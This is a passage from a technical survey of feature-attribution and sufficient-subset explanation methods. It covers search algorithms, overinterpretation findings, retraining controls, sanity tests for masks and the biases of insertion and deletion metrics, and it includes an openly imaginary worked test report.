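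Finding the smallest set is much harder still. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied functions with d yes-or-no inputs. They call a set of inputs δ-relevant if fixing it and randomizing the rest leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. The NP part comes from searching through the possible sets, and the PP part comes from checking each set by counting how many settings of the other inputs preserve the output.

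Sampling makes the checking easier if a small error is acceptable. 220 random fills are enough to tell a probability of at least 0.9 from one below 0.8 correctly at least two times in three, and repeating the test makes an error less likely. The search remains hard because the limit that Macdonald and colleagues stated for rate-distortion masks also applies here. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1, while simply keeping all d inputs already achieves a factor of d.

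The proof combines a logic puzzle with a long block of extra inputs. If the puzzle has a solution, a small set of inputs is enough to determine the output; otherwise, any sufficient set must include nearly the whole block. An algorithm that could reliably tell these cases apart could therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

SIS avoids this problem by using one fixed fill, so that checking a set takes one evaluation, and by guaranteeing only that no single feature can be removed. The same compromise appears in work on simpler models. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that even for decision trees, finding minimal or minimum-size explanations of this probabilistic kind can be hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows that locally minimal sets, from which no single feature can be removed, can be found in polynomial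 time for decision trees and several other families of models.

### Local search in text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares search methods on BERT-based text classifiers, using about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. The paper's own method, Parallel Local Search, starts ten searches from random sets of words of the permitted size. Each search tries a neighbouring set and moves to it only if the result improves. Unlike greedy selection, this method can drop a word it chose earlier.

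They measured sufficiency by the fall in confidence when only the selected words remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness by the fall when the selected words are removed (higher is better). The table shows the results in percentage points for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The "mask-trained" columns are for models also trained on masked texts.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, mask-trained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, mask-trained |
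|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | **−1.2** | **−3.5** | **72.8** | **47.8** |
| Random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Gradient search | 5.1 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 17.7 |

Hase and colleagues modelled their gradient search on Fong and Vedaldi's method. It did worse than random search in all 20 comparisons across the five datasets in their main results. Gradients may still work for text, since the study tested only one version and DiffMask's gates work differently. But random search takes only a few lines of code, and a more elaborate method should have to outperform it with the same number of passes.

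Hase and colleagues are also concerned about the masked text itself. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a mask token that the model never saw in training. The model's output for that token depends largely on its random starting weights and other chance factors in training, and so does any explanation based on that output. They argue that such an explanation misleads people, who expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

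Their remedy adds a heavily masked copy of every text to each training batch, with the original label. It made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked text and lowered accuracy on unmasked text by 0.7 points on average. It also nearly eliminated the differences between masking methods. Before this training, replacing words with zero vectors was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token.

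After the extra training, short explanations often looked worse. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the sufficiency score of random search, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 to 15.4. Much of the earlier success therefore came from the ordinary model's unreliable response to masked text. However, the explanations now describe the retrained model, so anyone who has to explain a model already in use can't apply this remedy without replacing that model.

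### Searching image regions

Recent methods for vision-language models make discrete search affordable by dividing the image into a few dozen superpixels, which are patches of similar colour that tend to follow object edges. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduced EAGLE, which explains any chosen words in a model's response. It divides the image into 64 regions and scores a set S by

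F(S) = Σ p(word | only S visible) + Σ (1 − p(word | S removed))

EAGLE's hybrid objective, F, takes two model runs to score a set of regions S, one with S visible and one with S removed. At each step, EAGLE adds the region that raises F the most, then rescores the remaining regions. Ranking 64 regions requires scoring 2,080 sets, which takes 4,160 runs. Chen and colleagues give the number of runs as 2,080, but later measurements on Qwen2.5-VL-3B agree with the higher figure.

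On image captions from the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE had an insertion area of 0.701 and a deletion area of 0.460, compared with 0.560 and 0.507 for iGOS++. It used 17.7 gigabytes of graphics memory, while iGOS++ used 96.9. Both terms of EAGLE's objective contributed. Removing the deletion term raised the deletion area to 0.525, and removing the preservation term lowered the insertion area to 0.618.

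EAGLE builds its set by forward selection, and its deletion term doesn't remove that method's weakness. In the four-feature example, feature 3 raises F by 0.6, while features 1 and 2 raise it by 0.4 each, so EAGLE would also take feature 3 first.

Greedy selection has a guarantee if the objective is submodular, which means a feature never helps more when added later than when added earlier. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this hybrid objective is not submodular except in a trivial case. A region's gain when added first equals its gain when added last, because both gains depend on the same four images: the region alone, the empty image, the full image and the image without the region. If gains could only shrink, they would therefore have to stay constant, and the regions couldn't interact. In the example, feature 1 adds 0.4 when it comes first or last but 1.0 when it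 comes right after feature 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective isn't strictly submodular and cite a weaker guarantee, which depends on how far the objective departs from submodularity.

### Fewer calls with PhaseWin

PhaseWin avoids scoring every remaining region after each choice. At the start of a phase, it scores them all and selects the best. It pools regions with nearly as large a gain, discards those with a tiny gain and leaves the others for the next phase. It then rescores only the most promising regions in the pool, and begins a new phase when their gains drop. An earlier version, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), applied the idea to models that find objects in images.

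With 50 regions and CLIP ViT-L/14 as the classifier, PhaseWin reached an insertion area of 0.799 with 872 model calls per image. Greedy search reached 0.824 with 1,736 calls, and RISE reached 0.636 with 5,000. The gap between PhaseWin and greedy search was larger when Gu and colleagues looked for evidence of the correct class in images that the network had misclassified. On one CLIP network, the insertion area was 0.275 with greedy search and 0.219 with PhaseWin.

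Gu and colleagues' figures don't show the reduction from quadratic to linear growth in calls that they say their experiments confirm. For object detection on COCO, doubling the number of regions from 50 to 100 raised PhaseWin's calls from 537 to 2,853, a factor of 5.3, while greedy search's calls rose by a factor of 4. The researchers widened the search window and changed the stopping rule for 100 regions, which probably explains much of the increase. PhaseWin still made fewer calls than greedy search at both sizes, but its calls grow linearly only when the settings stay fixed.

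### CoPAIR and TRACE

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* introduces two ways to avoid a bad first choice. CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, scores each group, and then tests every pair of the highest-scoring groups. The regions in the best group or pair go first in the ranking, and greedy search or PhaseWin ranks the rest. Testing pairs catches evidence that works only in combination, but a large group can include irrelevant background.

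TRACE searches directly for the best set of exactly k regions. It draws random sets of that size, scores them, keeps the best, and makes the regions in those sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. Its theoretical analysis uses five rounds of 32 sets, which takes 160 calls if the score includes only the preservation term. In the four-feature example with k = 2, TRACE could draw {1, 2}, which forward selection never tries. The user must choose k in advance, and the result can vary between runs.

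In the analysis, 160 purely random draws have an estimated 55 percent chance of finding a set that scores at least 80 percent of the maximum, if 0.5 percent of all sets score that high. If each round also multiplies the odds of drawing such a set by 1.5, the chance rises to 88 percent. Both the 0.5 percent and the factor of 1.5 are assumptions, so these estimates illustrate how the search can help but don't measure how often it succeeds.

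The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture.

| Method | Model calls | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGOS++ | not comparable | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| Greedy search | 4,150 | 0.931 | 0.371 |
| PhaseWin | 2,240 | 0.925 | 0.416 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 2,100 | 0.930 | 0.421 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy search | 4,090 | **0.935** | 0.369 |
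| TRACE, then greedy search | 3,980 | **0.935** | **0.367** |

The better starting point makes little difference here, while the gap between the discrete searches and iGOS++ is large. Part of that gap comes from the test, which adds and removes whole regions in the order given. Greedy search optimizes almost exactly what the test measures, while iGOS++ produces a finer map that has to be averaged over regions. On image classifiers, TRACE and CoPAIR often improved insertion but worsened deletion. With CLIP RN101, starting greedy search from TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion area from 0.046 to 0.072.

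On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, applying a single TRACE mask to the image corrected 94.4 percent of 270 wrong answers from Qwen and 96.0 percent of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. iGOS++ corrected 72.6 and 70.3 percent, respectively.

These repairs can't correct a model in use, because the search needs to be given the right answer. With only two possible answers and many masks to try, some mask may produce the desired answer whether or not it marks real evidence. A useful control would be to run the same search on questions the model answered correctly and measure how often it finds a mask that produces the wrong answer. If the success rate were similar, the repairs would mostly show how easily masking changes the model's answer.

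### Discrete or gradient search

Discrete search needs only scores, while gradient search needs the model's weights and enough memory to run backpropagation. This difference matters most for large models, as EAGLE's memory use shows.

The running time of discrete search depends on the number of features. One backward pass gives a slope for each of the 50,176 pixels of a photograph, but discrete search needs a separate evaluation for every change it considers. With a few dozen regions, this disadvantage disappears. On the RePOPE questions with Qwen, TRACE took 15.8 seconds per image, compared with 22 seconds for iGOS++. Using more regions may not help much. Going from 36 to 64 regions raised EAGLE's insertion area only from 0.687 to 0.701 but needs about three times as many model runs.

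On/off features rule out artifacts made of barely visible changes, but a mask of zeros and ones can still be an artifact, like the free mask in the linear example. The protection against artifacts in EAGLE and its successors comes mainly from using regions, which are too coarse to form a pattern of specks. The outlines of these regions can still add edges to the image, and when the evidence is smaller than a region, the selected region also includes the evidence's surroundings.

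Whether a search finds interacting features depends more on the particular search than on whether it uses gradients. Suppose the score in the four-feature example varies smoothly as m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁m₂)·0.6·m₃, and each kept feature adds a penalty of 0.1. If every feature starts at 0.5, gradient descent first raises features 1, 2 and 3. Once features 1 and 2 are fully kept, feature 3 contributes nothing, so the penalty pushes it back to 0, leaving {1, 2}. Greedy forward selection can't drop feature 3 after choosing it first. But if every feature starts at 0.1, gradient descent keeps only feature 3 and gets stuck at a score of 0.6.

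Discrete search suits short texts, tabular data and models whose weights are inaccessible, and backward selection is practical for up to a few hundred features. Gradient search is the practical option for fine detail in images. The two also work well in sequence. If a finished preservation mask keeps 40 cells and those cells alone still reach τ, backward selection over them takes 820 evaluations and returns a subset from which no single cell can be removed without falling below τ.

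## When a sufficient subset looks like nonsense

A minimal sufficient subset sometimes contains nothing a person would recognize. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, SIS often returns a few dozen scattered pixels on which the network is still 99 percent confident. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that have no visible meaning. These pixels may be real evidence that the network learned to use, or they may be an artifact of the search, which tests a great many masked images to find one that keeps the score high.

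### Batched Gradient SIS

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so Carter and colleagues could search it with the original SIS procedure in 30 to 60 seconds. ImageNet photographs are far too large for that, so Batched Gradient SIS uses slopes instead of trial removals:

1. Use the gradient to estimate how much masking each remaining pixel would raise or lower the class probability.
2. Permanently mask the k pixels whose loss should raise the probability most or, if none would raise it, lower it least.
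3. Repeat until nothing is left, then restore the groups in reverse order until the probability reaches τ.

With k = 100, a photograph of 50,176 pixels takes 502 steps. The result is still sufficient, because the network's score on the final subset has to reach τ. But a slope only predicts the effect of a small change, so it is no longer guaranteed that removing any single pixel would bring the score below τ.

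### Fifty-one pixels of a photograph

At a threshold of 0.99, the average subset for the three CIFAR-10 networks covered 2.2 to 2.5 percent of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. For their main experiment, Carter and colleagues kept the 5 percent of pixels that backward selection ranked last for removal, 51 per image, and set the rest to the dataset mean. The networks were slightly more confident on these pixels than on whole images, by 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

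| Network and input | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, whole images | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.48 | 94.76 | 93.27 |
| Original network, random 5% | 9.98 | 10.08 | 10.02 |
| New network trained on selected 5% | 92.49 | 94.96 | 92.60 |
| New network trained on random 5% | 50.25 | 51.27 | 53.66 |

The second row is weak evidence, because the search keeps whatever pixels preserve the network's own prediction. The fourth row provides the main evidence. The new networks in that row were never trained on whole images, yet they classified the selected pixels of unseen photographs almost as well as ordinary networks classify whole photographs. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain valid statistical patterns in the dataset.

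People struggled to classify images from those patterns. Four participants classified 100 images at each of three subset sizes. They got 19.2 percent right with 5 percent of the pixels, 40.0 percent with 30 percent and 68.2 percent with half, compared with about 94 percent for people who see whole images. The new networks had an advantage over the participants because they had trained on thousands of such subsets, while the participants received no training images. The participants also saw no random subsets, so the test doesn't show whether the selected pixels are unusually hard to recognise or whether random subsets of the same size would be just as hard.

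On ImageNet, the image classifier Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1 percent of the image to stay at least 90 percent confident. For a pizza, the subset lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda it included bamboo. Across 1,000 photographs, the selected pixels were concentrated along the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

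Carter and colleagues' own checks on CIFAR-10 weaken that conclusion. Batched Gradient SIS produced subsets near the edges there too, but the original procedure mostly did not. Its one exception, a band of pixels along the bottom border for ResNet20, shifted towards the centre when they broke ties at random. They reply that all of these subsets are valid because each passed the threshold. Each subset is indeed sufficient, but if two searches on the same network find different places, neither can be described as the part of the image the network relies on. The original procedure is too slow for ImageNet, so the same check isn't available for the border pixels found there.

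Retraining on ImageNet also gave a weaker result than on CIFAR-10. Inception v3 had a top-1 accuracy of 77.2 percent on whole images. New networks reached 71.4 percent on the selected 10 percent of pixels and 64.5 percent on a random 10 percent. Top-5 accuracy was higher on the random pixels, at 85.4 percent against 83.7 percent. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so 10 percent is about 8,900 pixels, as many as in a 94 by 94 thumbnail. Most of the retrained accuracy can therefore be explained without a hidden pattern.

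### Questions reduced to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already found the same behaviour in text. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word, as measured by the gradient, as long as the prediction stays the same. It uses beam search to help find the shortest result.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" describes an experiment on SQuAD, a test in which a model picks the answer to a question from a paragraph. Only the question was shortened. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The average reduced question had 2.3 words. Human accuracy, measured by F1, fell from 80.58 on the full questions to 31.72 on the reduced ones. When crowd workers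 compared a reduced question with a random selection of the same number of words, they preferred the reduced one only 53.7 percent of the time.

The paragraph stayed visible throughout, so the model may have been able to pick the answer without a question. In that case, SIS would return nothing. Running the model on an empty question would show whether "did" contributed anything.

Input reduction does not leave nonsense for every model. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied it to a BERT model that judges the sentiment towards a particular item in a text. Most of the reduced texts the paper discusses still made sense, but these were selected examples, and the procedure never removed the words naming the item.

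### Real statistics or unreliable confidence

Carter and colleagues argue that nonsensical sufficient subsets contain real patterns in the dataset that predict the class but mean nothing to people, and that networks learn these patterns because training rewards only accuracy. Feng and colleagues attribute the subsets to overconfidence. A masked input is off-manifold, and training does not teach the model to be uncertain about it, so a high score on that input is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary inputs.

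Patterns of the kind Carter and colleagues describe certainly exist. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained face-recognition networks to favour features that people can't interpret, and the networks remained accurate. But their result doesn't show that a particular search has found such features in an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, networks mostly failed to recognize the sufficient subsets of another network trained on the same data. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8 percent on them, ResNet20 29.2 percent and VGG16 27.5 percent. If the subsets contained general patterns of the dataset, the other networks might be expected to do better. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different patterns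 and that each network learns its own selection. The adversarial explanation fits equally well, since a pattern that exploits one network's quirks should also fail on another.

An experiment on text gave the opposite result. Feng and colleagues took 150 reduced sentences from SNLI, where a model decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), and gave them to a network with a different architecture. This network made the same prediction as the original one 81.3 percent of the time. Earlier work had shown that a classifier can learn SNLI labels from the hypotheses alone, so a shared pattern in the data is the more likely explanation for the text result.

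Feng and colleagues also tested overconfidence by fine-tuning the models to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced inputs. Accuracy on full SQuAD questions went from 77.4 to 78.0 percent, while the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The reduced Tesla question was now "spend Astor money on ?", and human accuracy on reduced questions rose to 51.6 percent. Since accuracy on full questions did not fall, the model evidently did not need to be confident on fragments like "did" to answer full questions. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened questions did not produce this improvement.

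The table's row for random pixels shows that a new network can reach about 50 percent accuracy from a random 5 percent of the pixels, while the original networks do no better than guessing. An ordinary network's output on a masked image is therefore a poor guide to what information the image contains.

Two changes made the subsets larger. Averaging five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.17 to 96.07 percent, and the ensemble needed more pixels than its individual networks did. Input dropout, which blanks a random 20 percent of pixels during both training and testing, lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but raised it by about 5 to 6 points on corrupted ones. Carter and colleagues recommend both changes because larger subsets were easier for people to classify. Neither result settles which explanation is right. Averaging would enlarge the subsets whether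 the networks had learned different real patterns or had different quirks, and dropout both makes masked images more like the training data and disrupts fragile patterns.

### What retraining can settle

Retraining seems to answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because the new networks see masked images from the start. If they can predict the class of unseen images, the subsets must contain information about the class, but that information may come from the choice of pixels instead of the photograph. Similarly, someone can spell "dog" by picking out letters from a page about cats without changing any of them.

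The choice of pixels has more than enough capacity to encode a class label. Choosing 51 pixels out of 1,024 can carry up to about 288 bits, while identifying one of ten classes takes 3.3. The choice also depends on the class the original network predicted, because the search selects pixels that support it.

Rong and colleagues describe the problem exactly. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, then

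I(x′; C) = I(C; x′|M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M|x′)

where I is mutual information. The left side limits how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is what the pixel values reveal once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask reveals by itself. The last is what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the masked image.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a grey patch covers the object. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0, but the patch's position reveals the class, so the second is 1 bit. That position is visible in the image, so the last term is 0 and a retrained network can be right every time. If the fill blended in perfectly, the last term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

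Rong and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training a network on masks alone, without a single pixel value. Using masks from gradient-based heat maps, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for whole images. They did not test SIS masks, but Carter and colleagues' own supplement suggests the same problem. It gives the accuracy of new networks trained on pixels that another network had chosen:

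| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels. A new ResNet20 scored 94.88 percent on 51 pixels selected by ResNet18, although the same architecture reaches only 92.52 percent on whole images. The simplest explanation is that the choice of pixels encodes ResNet18's prediction, and the new network learns to decode it. The pixels are predictive for any architecture, as Carter and colleagues conclude from these results, but much of the predictive information may have come from ResNet18.

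A direct control would be to assign each image a random class, select pixels that support that class, and train a new network to predict the class from those pixels. If the network succeeded on unseen images, that would show that the search had encoded the class in its selection of pixels. Training on the masks alone would be simpler, but it would miss any information about the class carried by the colours of the selected pixels.

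Even a clean retraining result would be better evidence about the dataset than about the original network. New ResNets trained on the selected pixels got only about 21 percent of whole images right, so they had learned something quite different from the networks they were meant to explain. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes a similar point about text. A model trained on hypotheses alone can do well on SNLI, which shows that an ordinary model could ignore the premise. But when the premises were edited by hand to create cases that a hypothesis-only model must get wrong, ordinary models still got most of them right.

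A failed retraining doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) adds a code word to each sentence in a pair, and only the two code words together reveal the label. For instance, A with B means that the second sentence follows from the first, while A with F means that it contradicts the first. A model trained on one sentence learns nothing from its code word, but a model trained on both can predict the label from the code words alone.

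### Newer vision and language models

Carter and colleagues show similar subsets for one vision transformer, but Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran the broadest later test in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They searched for small sufficient sets of pixels for 15 ImageNet models, requiring only that the top label stay the same. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4 percent of the image on average, and one version of ConvNeXt-V2 Huge needed 5.0 percent. The sets for different architectures overlapped little, with Dice scores (where 1 means identical) between 0.14 and 0.30. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the large models may be overfitting or may cope better with masked images.

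Their results differ from those of Carter and colleagues, and the search method seems to explain the difference. Inception v3 needed 23.9 percent of the image to keep its label, compared with 9.1 percent to keep 90 percent confidence in the earlier study. Keeping 90 percent confidence is the stricter requirement and should take more pixels, even though the earlier study included only confidently classified images, so its search method, Batched Gradient SIS, was probably much better at finding small sets. In earlier tests of Kelly and colleagues' search tool, the sets also almost always touched the object instead of gathering at the border.

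A small subset does not reliably indicate that a prediction is wrong. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images, but Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified ImageNet images had subsets larger by 2.6 percent of the image area.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65.3 percent of the characters from language model prompts containing worked examples while preserving the output. The figure reached 87.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Worked examples often repeat one another, so this is better evidence that the prompts were redundant than that the models rely on meaningless fragments.

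Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give a clearer case of a real but unintended pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models on facts from several subject areas, using a different grammatical pattern for each area. The largest model completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in the familiar wording and 93 percent when antonyms changed the meaning, but only 40 percent when the facts were written in another area's pattern. Random words in the familiar pattern lowered accuracy to 13 percent, so the answer "France", which one model gave to the nonsense prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", was not typical of these models. No search had selected the prompts for their effect on the model, so the drop from 94 to 40 percent can't be an artifact of optimization.

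## Testing a mask before trusting it

A network can assign 99 percent confidence to a class based on a few dozen scattered pixels, so a strong effect on the score doesn't show that a mask marks real evidence. Six further tests catch many of the ways a mask can mislead. Some take a single pass through the network and others require a new optimization, but none requires retraining the network or knowing beforehand what it relies on.

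### Reruns, new fills and small shifts

The first test is to run the optimizer about five times with different random seeds, and with different starting masks if the method normally uses a fixed one, then compare both the masks and their scores. If the masks differ and one scores clearly better, the other runs probably got stuck or stopped too early. If they differ but score equally well, the photograph may contain redundant evidence, and no single mask should represent all of it.

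Large regions overlap by chance, so a measured overlap needs to be compared with the overlap expected between unrelated regions. Two unrelated regions that each cover a fraction *a* of the image have an intersection over union of about *a*/(2 − *a*). This is 0.05 when each region covers 10 percent of the image and 0.33 when each covers half.

Next, score the finished mask with a fill that the optimizer didn't use. The raw scores aren't directly comparable, because a fully blurred photograph often keeps some of its class probability while a grey one keeps almost none. For a deletion mask, a fairer figure is the share of the possible fall that it achieves:

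(f[1] − f[m]) / (f[1] − f[0])

Here f[0] is the score when the same fill covers the whole image. If the share drops sharply with the new fill, the mask supports a claim only about the old fill. Optimizing a second mask with the new fill then shows whether the selected region moves.

The third test is to round the mask to zeros and ones and shift it by a pixel or two. If the effect disappears, it depended on faint mask values or exact alignment, as many artifacts do. If the effect remains, a coarser artifact may still be causing it, such as a hard grey edge across a smooth sky.

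### Random weights and random regions

A mask can look sensible because it follows the edges in the photograph, regardless of what the network has learned. Researchers can check for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and optimizing a new mask for the same photograph, a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for heat maps in 2018. If the two masks look alike, the original mask's shape comes from the photograph, the fill or the starting mask.

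Fong and colleagues randomized VGG16 layer by layer, from last to first, and their extremal masks changed visibly. Trędowicz and colleagues randomized every weight and repeated the SEAMS optimization on 100 photographs. The masks from the trained and random networks had an average intersection over union of only 0.042. Their correlation was 0.278, about the same as the 0.266 between class-probability masks for two different trained networks. Some of that correlation may come from using the same photograph.

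This test can expose a mask that doesn't depend on the network, but passing it is only weak evidence that a mask is right. A randomized classifier gives nearly the same class probability for every image, so a preservation mask that only has to match that probability can shrink to almost nothing. It would then differ from the original mask whether or not the original was right. Fixing the mask's area avoids this problem. An adversarial artifact would also pass the test, because it depends on the network's exact weights.

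The fifth test compares the selected region with other regions of the same area, since any large enough hole lowers the score. The test moves a copy of the region to about a hundred random positions that don't overlap the original and applies the same fill at each. If many copies lower the score as much as the original does, the hole's size and the fill are enough to explain the effect.

This control matters because random damage can also change a network's answer. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* shows examples in which replacing random pixels did so while most of the picture was still visible. In its comparison of heat maps, deleting the top-ranked pixels often failed to separate real maps from random ones on any of four networks. The copies should keep the shape of the original region, because scattered pixels create far more edges than one compact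 hole of the same area.

The optimizer tried many masks before arriving at this one, while the copies are unselected, so doing better than the copies is not a significance test. For a preservation mask, a harder comparison is to optimize a mask of the same area for a class that is not in the photograph, much as Wagner and colleagues did. If that mask also reaches a high score, the optimizer can create evidence for a class as easily as it can find evidence already in the photograph.

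### Editing the photograph by hand

The last test uses an image editor instead of the mask to remove the marked object, so that the result still looks like a photograph. In a second copy, the tester removes an unmarked object of similar size. Writing down the expected result first helps. If both the mask and the edit lower the score, the object matters and the fill alone doesn't explain the effect. If only the mask lowers it, the fill or the outline of the hole is the more likely cause. Fong and Vedaldi checked the spoon and the truck bumper in a similar way, but they perturbed boxes in the image instead of removing the objects realistically.

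Agreement with another explanation method is a poor substitute for these tests. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so disagreement is normal. Two methods can also agree because they share a weakness.

### An illustrative test report

This example uses an imaginary photograph and imaginary figures. A classifier labels the photograph "toaster", and a deletion mask marks the two slices of bread sticking out of the top. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it, so the test starts with the mask's settings.

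| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Score | Probability of "toaster", 0.92 on the original |
| Objective and area | Deletion, 8 percent of the image |
| Fill | Blur (0.05 when it covers the whole image) |
| Finished mask | 0.14, or 90 percent of the possible fall |
| Five seeds | 0.12 to 0.17, average intersection over union 0.71 (0.04 by chance) |
| Same mask with grey fill | 0.31, or 67 percent of the possible fall (0.01 when all grey) |
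| Mask rounded to 0 and 1 | 0.17 |
| Rounded mask shifted by 2 pixels | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| New mask on random weights, same area | Intersection over union with the original 0.05 |
| 99 copies of the region elsewhere | 0.52 to 0.93, median 0.86 |
| Bread removed by hand | 0.55 |
| Lever removed by hand | 0.90 |
| Bread kept, everything else blurred | 0.09 |

The reruns, the rounding and the shift show no sign of an artifact, but removing the bread with a realistic hand edit lowers the probability by only 0.37, less than half the 0.78 drop from the mask. The bread matters, but probably either the blur had an effect of its own or the mask also covered part of the slots. The bread alone scores only 0.09, so it is not sufficient.

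The network's confidence in this photograph seems to depend partly on the bread. Showing that the network generally associates toasters with bread would require making the same edit to many photographs.

### Why insertion and deletion scores favour optimized masks

Researchers who compare explanation methods usually average a score over many images, most often the deletion or insertion area. For optimized masks, these scores are partly circular. If an image has d pixels, the deletion area is

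(1/d)·Σ f(image with its i top-ranked pixels replaced), for i = 1 to d

Apart from the penalties, optimizing a deletion mask of k pixels minimizes the k-th term of this sum, and optimizing a preservation mask maximizes the corresponding term of the insertion curve. A plain gradient map isn't optimized for either quantity, so if it scores worse, that is partly because it was computed for a different purpose.

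A good deletion score confirms that replacing the mask's chosen pixels lowers the output, but it doesn't show that those pixels contain evidence. In the linear example with 50,176 pixels, the image contained no object. Removing the positive pixels first lowers the score to about −25 at the halfway point, and removing the rest brings it back to zero. The average along the curve is about −12.5, the lowest of any ranking, so a meaningless scatter of pixels gets the best possible deletion score.

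Scoring the masks with a new fill or on another network reduces the advantage. Comparing optimized masks only with each other doesn't remove it, because each method tends to do best on the measure closest to its objective, as SEAMS and iGOS++ did on ViT-B/16.

### When the metric's fill decides the winner

*Back to the Baseline* analyses the effect of the fill in a linear model. Replacing element i with rᵢ lowers the score by wᵢ·(xᵢ − rᵢ), and the deletion area is smallest when the largest drops come first. With zero as the fill, the best ranking is therefore by wᵢ·xᵢ. Integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the product of gradient and input all give this ranking. If the fill lowers every element by the same average amount, the best ranking is by wᵢ alone. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, give this ranking.

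The paper's derivation of the second result has a sign error. It adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed element, which raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so removing the largest weights first gives the largest deletion area instead of the smallest. The result holds if the noise is subtracted.

The earlier two-element model, with w = (3, 1) and x = (0, 2), shows the reversal. The gradient ranks the first element higher, while the mask derivative with a zero fill ranks the second higher. The table gives the sum of the scores after each of the two removals, and a lower total is better.

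| Fill used by the metric | First element removed first | Second element removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 = **0** |
| Original value minus noise (0.5 on average) | 0.5 + 0 = **0.5** | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

Each ranking scores best once, although the model and the input are the same. An optimized mask has a further advantage when the benchmark uses the same fill that the mask was trained with.

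The fill also affects the ranking in real networks. *Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, and their order on the deletion measure depended heavily on the fill. The order on the insertion measure was more stable, but this stability reflects a flaw in the measure. The insertion curve starts from a fully replaced image, and about 80 percent of the area under it came from images unlike the training data, so the measure mostly rewards methods that quickly make such an image resemble the training data. Most of the area under the deletion curve came from images closer to the training data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area to get a more stable measure, but the result still depended on the fill.

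The paper's remedy is to generate a separate fill image for each network, optimized to make the input to the network's final layer zero. This fill removed class information more efficiently than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data. A ranking based on it still depends on one choice of fill, so it makes sense to report results for several fills.

### What ROAD and retraining repair

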